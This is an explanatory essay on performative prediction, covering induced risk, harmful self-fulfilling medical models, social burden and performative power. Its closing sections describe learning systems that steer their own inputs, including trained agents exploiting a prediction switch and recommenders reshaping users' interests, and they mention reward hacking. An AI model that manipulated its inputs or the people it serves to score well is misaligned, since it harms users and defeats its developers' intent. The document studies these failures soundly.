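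*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* identifies three situations where the effect can be recovered: the predictions were partly random, they took only a few discrete values, or the old model was much more flexible than it needed to be. In the random case, the developer could give half of the people with X = +1 a forecast of 70% and the other half 80%. The true chances would be 74% and 76%, which gives e = 0.2 and m = 0.2. The developer would need about 3,750 people in each group to measure this difference with a standard error of one percentage point. Discrete predictions can help because people just above and just below a cutoff have similar features but get different predictions. In all three situations, the institution must have recorded its predictions at the time.

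Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, ask how average outcomes would change if an institution started or stopped using a system. They show that an analyst can't in general estimate this change from records of only one of the two situations. The analyst needs either a randomized experiment or additional variables, measured in both situations, that account for the whole difference. In an early-warning system, the additional variable could be whether a student got help.

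Suppose old records show that students of a certain kind graduate 40% of the time without help and 80% with it. The school runs the system for a month and sees that staff help 70% of the students it flags. Without waiting years for the labels, the school can estimate that 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of the flagged students will graduate, so a prediction of "drop out" will be wrong 68% of the time. But the estimate is wrong if staff used to choose whom to help based on factors missing from the records, such as a student's motivation, because the 80% would then partly reflect those factors. Boeken and colleagues also extend their method to data with selectively missing labels.

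### What a finite sample can guarantee

Ordinary statistics are enough to estimate the induced risk of a classifier already in use if the population has settled and the labels come from a random sample. If rule B makes 160 errors in such a sample of 1,000 applicants, a 95% confidence interval for its induced risk is about 13.7% to 18.3%.

When labels are scarce, prediction-powered inference can narrow the interval. It uses a machine learning model to predict the missing labels and a small labeled sample to correct for the model's average error. For example, if the lender has 500 labeled applicants, 20,000 unlabeled ones, and a model that predicts with 95% accuracy whether rule B made a mistake, the margin of error falls from about 3.2 percentage points to 2.0. The labeled applicants must still be a random sample of all applicants, so labels from accepted applicants alone aren't enough.

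*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) extends this technique to models that change their own data. It proves central limit theorems for retraining, which give confidence regions for the parameters of the stable model. A longer paper from the same group, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), gives a complete procedure for computing confidence intervals from data. A confidence region for the stable model can be very precise but provide little information about induced risk. For the coin, the region would shrink toward q = 0.25 as the data accumulate, although induced loss is lowest at q = 1/3.

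An institution may care more about never deploying a very bad model than about finding the best one. The bound from the bandit method can help it choose which models are safe to deploy. Suppose the coin's developer must keep the squared loss at or below 0.20. After deploying q = 0.25, the developer can be sure that every q from 0.20 to 0.30 meets this limit. Deploying q = 0.30 then shows that values up to about 0.349 also meet it, including the induced-optimal 1/3. The developer can therefore reach the best model in two further deployments without risking a loss above the limit.

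This ignores sampling error, which would make the steps smaller. A more serious problem is that the developer has to know ε. Comparing the data from two deployments can show that an assumed ε is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the population might react more strongly to an untried model.

### Field measurements

There are few real measurements to test this theory against. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a shift caused by a model's own predictions. Most of the experiments in this literature take real or invented features and simulate the response. Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2015 to 2020.

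Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test for whether predictions affect the data. The institution temporarily ignores its model and divides the range of a feature into blocks, predicting 1 in some blocks and 0 in the others. After a fixed number of cases it swaps the 1s and 0s, and it keeps alternating. If cases of some kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, since other trends are unlikely to follow the swaps. In simulations, longer periods between swaps made real effects easier to detect. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the setting. 20% is high for a statistical test set to a 1% level, although Gower-Winter and colleagues call the results promising. Few banks or hospitals would agree to make arbitrary predictions for long enough to run the test.

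*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports the best field experiment so far, which used a browser extension to rearrange web search results before the user saw them. For each new search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, almost all on Google.

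Google's first result received 43% of clicks when the extension did not change the page and 24% when it swapped the first two results. Moving the first result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of cases where Google showed a shopping box, a lower position combined with advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%.

The experiment measured how far a search engine can steer clicks, but its result can easily be converted into an error rate. The prediction that the user will click on Google's first choice was wrong 57% of the time when that result was at the top and 76% of the time when it was in second place. The prediction was the same in both cases, so the 19-percentage-point difference comes from the order of the results.

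Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried are close to stable, which means click data would give a search engine little reason to change any of them. Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did there, so its ranking also reflects what users want.

The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not be typical, although the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The experiment also measured only the immediate response. Its design relied on the assumption that rearranging one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next, and the changes were small enough that test users didn't seem to notice them. An earlier Bing experiment, part of the Commission's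 investigation of Google, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. If a search engine kept putting worse results first, people might learn to scroll past them, and the long-run effect could be quite different from the effect measured over these five months.

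## What a low induced risk does not show

Two premises are needed to conclude that an institution should deploy whichever of two classifiers has the lower induced risk. The loss must capture everything that matters about a classifier's effects, and the population the classifier induces must be no worse off than it would be under the alternative. The institution can't check the second premise from an error rate, because people can become easier to predict by becoming worse off.

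### Forecasts that fail because they help

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 80 of them would, so the flags would be wrong 20% of the time. The staff treat all 100 and prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating. Only 20 patients now deteriorate, so the flags are wrong 80% of the time. The forecast is self-defeating, and its error rate rose because the staff used it to prevent deterioration.

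Now suppose the hospital deploys a model that predicts recovery for the same 100 patients. The staff leave them untreated, 80 deteriorate, and the predictions are again wrong 80% of the time. The two models have the same induced risk, although 60 more patients deteriorate under the second. If the treatment saved 70 patients instead of 60, the first model's flags would be wrong 90% of the time, and the second model would have the lower induced risk.

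The same problem affects any warning that people can act on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If the system works well, most of the collisions it predicts don't happen.

A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw the useful model or retrain it, which could be worse. In the latest records, only 20% of such patients deteriorate, so the retrained model predicts recovery, the staff stop treating them, and 80% deteriorate again. Boeken and colleagues call this distortion of the records performative bias, and they propose training such an alarm to predict what would happen if nobody used it. For these patients that forecast is 80%, however many the staff save. But once the system is in use, the hospital can't get that forecast from its ordinary records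 alone.

### Forecasts that come true because they harm

Hospitals sometimes reserve a treatment for the patients with the best prospects, because it is scarce or has serious side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical center that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only the patients predicted to survive. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse prospects, so they are no longer treated. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is now treating the wrong patients.

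To put invented numbers on this, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and that 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive either way. The center can choose among four classifiers, and it treats exactly the patients whom the classifier predicts will survive:

| Predicted to survive, and treated | Induced risk | Survivors per 100 | Treated per 100 |
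|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors only | 30% | 40 | 50 |
| Nobody | 40% | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Fast-growing tumors only | 60% | 50 | 50 |

Induced risk ranks the four classifiers in exactly the wrong order. The one with the lowest error rate treats 50 patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from the 50 who would. The one with the highest error rate makes absurd forecasts, but it saves as many people as treating everyone does, while treating half as many patients.

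Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a random patient who has the predicted outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. When the center stops treating fast-growing tumors, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Their formal result covers a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and before deployment the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is never certain in either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that:

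- If treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome, the model is self-fulfilling. Deployment either gives treatment to the group with the higher forecast or takes it from the group with the lower one, and both widen the difference between the groups.
- If treatment lowers that probability in both groups, the AUC falls.
- Deployment harms a group exactly when it takes away a treatment that was helping the group or introduces one that hurts it.

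Together, these results apply to the radiotherapy case. If the outcome is survival, everyone previously received the treatment, and the treatment never lowers survival, any model whose use withdraws the treatment from a group it was helping is both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate the model is on past data. In simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

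A rise in AUC can also mean that deployment helped. There are four combinations of earlier policy (treat everyone or no one) and predicted outcome (good or bad), and a rise indicates harm in two of them and benefit in the other two. A hospital that knows its earlier policy can therefore interpret the change, but only if its situation is as simple as the model's.

Calibration is more informative than a low induced risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's forecasts match the actual rates both before and after deployment, then for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, a model calibrated on the old records forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors, but only 20% of these patients survive after deployment, and the discrepancy reveals the harm. If the center retrains the model on the new data, the forecast drops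 to 20% and the discrepancy disappears, although the harm continues.

Some harmful policies do raise induced risk. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less aggressively, more of them would do badly, and the model's error rate would rise.

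Comparing outcomes with and without the system, as Boeken and colleagues do, is more reliable than comparing errors. Deploying the radiotherapy model results in 10 fewer survivors per 100. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring the effect in a cluster randomized trial, which gives only some caregivers access to the model. A simple comparison of outcomes before and after deployment could also reflect other changes in care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that guidance on medical AI from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency concentrated on monitoring predictive performance, which would not catch models like this one.

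The comparison tests the second premise directly, but with three or more groups, the average can improve while a minority is harmed, because a gain for one group can outweigh a loss for another. This can't happen in the two-group setting, where deployment changes the care of only one group.

### Putting outcomes into the loss

Another reply is that these examples merely use the wrong loss. The definition of induced risk allows any loss, so the hospital could assign a loss of 1 to each patient who deteriorates and a loss of c to each treatment. Flagging the 100 patients then gives an average loss of 0.2 + c, and leaving them untreated gives 0.8. Flagging is better whenever c is below 0.6, regardless of how often the forecasts come true.

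This works if the hospital can state what it values. However, people will disagree about c, and a model trained for one value of c may be wrong for another. Kim and Perdomo point out that losses in this setting can express contradictory aims, such as pushing an outcome up or pushing it down, whereas nearly all ordinary losses reward accurate forecasts. Under the usual approach, a decision-maker who wants to explore a different aim has to retrain from scratch.

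Their alternative is a performative omnipredictor, a model that uses a person's features to estimate the probability of the outcome under each decision the institution could make. For the hospital's patients, it would give a 20% chance of deterioration with a flag and 80% without one. An administrator can then choose a loss and calculate the best decision for each patient without retraining the model.

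Standard regression can fail to produce such a model. In one of Kim and Perdomo's examples, an intervention raises the chance of a good outcome for one kind of person and lowers it equally for another, and the two kinds are equally common. A logistic regression that gives separate weights to the kind of person and the decision will forecast 50% for everyone, because neither matters on average, and that forecast is useless for any aim. Their algorithm instead compares the model's predicted loss with the real loss for every loss function and decision rule under consideration, and corrects the model whenever the two differ noticeably.

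Kim and Perdomo prove that, for every loss in the chosen set, the result is nearly as good as the best decision rule in a chosen class. The model's size depends on the complexity of those losses and rules, not on how complicated the real relationship is. The algorithm doesn't have to deploy each rule in turn, but it needs data with randomly assigned decisions. For the hospital, that would mean leaving some patients untreated when 80% of them are likely to deteriorate.

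The method also requires that decisions affect outcomes but not features, so it can't handle applicants who study, move their savings or game a test. It makes switching between aims easy, but it can't determine which one the hospital should adopt.

### Improvement and burden

Liu and colleagues listed as an open question whether minimizing induced risk leads to an "improved" distribution. The school example shows that it need not, because thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 both have an induced risk of 0 when preparing really teaches the coursework.

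At a threshold of 0.5, everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5 studies enough to become able, and 70% of applicants end up qualified. At 0.7, the same number of people study equally hard, but they are the ones who started between 0.5 and 0.7. They were already able, so the qualified share stays at 50%. Judging by induced risk alone, the school has no reason to prefer either threshold.

In the three-band lending example, rule B has the lower induced risk but raises the repayment rate less. Before deployment, 45% of applicants would repay. That share rises to 56% under rule A and 52% under rule B. The people whom rule A moves into the middle band repay more often than before, but whether each of them will repay is hard to predict.

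A's lower induced risk doesn't show that A is better for applicants. Per 1,000 people, A makes 550 loans that borrowers repay and 250 that end in default, compared with 380 and 20 under B. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a default not only costs the lender money but also impoverishes the borrower, an effect that supervised learning typically leaves out. If we count only these loans, A is better for borrowers if the benefit of a good loan is more than about 1.35 times the harm of a default. The error rate can't settle this because it doesn't measure how loans affect borrowers.

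Even when a classifier makes the right decision about someone, that person may have had to pay for it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define a classifier's social burden as the average cost that people with positive labels would have to bear to get accepted. In the gaming version of the school example, where each 0.1 of extra score costs an applicant 1 and admission is worth 2, the figures are:

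| Threshold | Induced risk | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |

The school makes no errors at 0.7 only because 40% of the able applicants learn test tricks to show that they are able. Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off between accuracy and burden holds generally when people game a classifier and their labels stay fixed. They assume that moving to features with a higher chance of a positive label takes more effort the further one goes, and that moving down takes none. Under these assumptions, any classifier that is more accurate after gaming than the source-optimal one also imposes a higher burden.

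They conclude that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two extremes. In the school example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half the errors and adds 0.1 to the burden, while raising it again to 0.7 removes the other half and adds 0.3. One of their own examples is an aid organization after a natural disaster. The people it wants to reach may find it very hard to change their features, but if the organization ignores gaming, it will waste scarce resources on people who don't need them.

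The burden can also differ between groups. If preparation costs one group twice as much, its burden at a threshold of 0.7 is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Because admission is worth 2, its members will prepare only if they need to add no more than 0.1, so the school rejects the able ones who started between 0.5 and 0.6. All the school's errors are then in this group. Milli and colleagues prove that the difference in burden grows with the threshold when one group faces higher costs. Under a further condition on costs, they prove the same when a group's qualified members tend to have weaker features.

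Milli and colleagues found the second pattern in FICO credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A stricter cutoff would therefore burden creditworthy black applicants more than creditworthy white applicants. They assumed the cost of raising a score, so they didn't measure the size of the burden.

The burden also depends on how precisely people respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among a broad class of assumptions about applicants' behavior, the usual assumption of perfect rationality leads to the induced-optimal rules with the highest social burden. An institution that overestimates how well people game its rule will set its threshold too high, which makes acceptance harder for honest applicants.

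### Accuracy that comes from power

A firm can lower its induced risk by steering people toward more predictable behavior, but its error rate doesn't show how much of its accuracy comes from knowing its users and how much from changing them. In *Performative Power*, Hardt and colleagues propose measuring the firm's ability to change them directly:

P = the largest value, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all participants u.

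Here z(u) is a participant's present data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a distance measure the investigator chooses. The definition doesn't use prices, competitors or market boundaries, which are hard to specify for online platforms.

Power limits the gain from steering. If a firm trains on its present data, its induced risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's power and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For an error rate, L is 1 if we set the distance to 1 when a person's data change at all and 0 otherwise. A firm that can change the data of at most 1% of people can then gain at most 4 percentage points by anticipating their response, so a larger gain would be evidence of greater power.

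Hardt and colleagues use a model of strategic classification to examine where this power comes from. People will spend no more on satisfying a classifier than its approval is worth to them compared with their other options. Suppose the school's applicants could get something worth 1.5 elsewhere. Admission is then worth only 0.5 more than the alternative, so they will add at most 0.05 to their scores. The induced-optimal threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the social burden falls from 0.4 to 0.025. The induced risk is 0 with or without the alternative, so it does not show how much power the school has.

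Power is greatest when a firm can set a separate rule for each person. With a single threshold, only the 20% of applicants just below it prepare. If the school could set each person's threshold 0.2 above their present score, everyone who started below 0.8 would prepare as much as they were willing to. Competition reduces this power. In the model, it falls to zero for both firms when they offer perfect substitutes and people choose whichever treats them better, but real platforms rarely offer perfect substitutes.

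In the experiment with rearranged search results, swapping the top two lowered the first one's share of clicks by 19 percentage points, so Google's power over those clicks is at least 0.19. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the study with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how much the order of results affects traffic, which a count of correctly predicted clicks doesn't measure.

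Performative power measures how much a firm can change people, but not whether the change is good for them, which an investigator has to judge separately. The hospital that saves 60 of its 100 flagged patients, for example, has a lot of power over their outcomes.

### Learning systems that change their own inputs

Krueger and colleagues study whether a training method can produce a system that steers its inputs, even though its developers meant it only to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it.

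The simplest test has no input features. The system predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0 and normally a variance of 1, and its loss is the squared error. If its predictions didn't affect the numbers, the best prediction would be 0 for both, with an average total loss of 2. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second has no randomness in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number and removes the whole loss of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

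Krueger and colleagues count a system as failing the test if it uses the switch, even though using it minimizes induced risk. They object because the developer wanted accurate predictions of the world as it was, and the loss didn't include that requirement.

Ordinary gradient training passes the test because it adjusts each prediction to fit the current data and ignores the prediction's effect on later data. Adding population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side, changes the result. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing 20% of copies with duplicates of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that happens to use the switch has a lower loss later, so the method duplicates it. With large populations, systems trained this way often failed the test, although the loss was the same as before.

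A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. A system trained to consider only the present reward should therefore never cooperate. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs, without any population. The system usually repeated its previous action, so in its records cooperating coincided with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had earned.

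Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the copies through separate environments. A copy that makes its environment more predictable then moves on, and another copy benefits. In both tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten copies and very frequent selection, the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

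The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. There, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were typically of a single type. A developer who compared training methods by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that changed users more. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it doesn't show how strongly they do so in reality.

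Later work extends the concern to generative models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a 2024 paper by Pan and others on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in ways its developers didn't want. The paper illustrates how a model's influence on its surroundings can encourage reward hacking, with harmful side effects that accuracy tests don't reveal.
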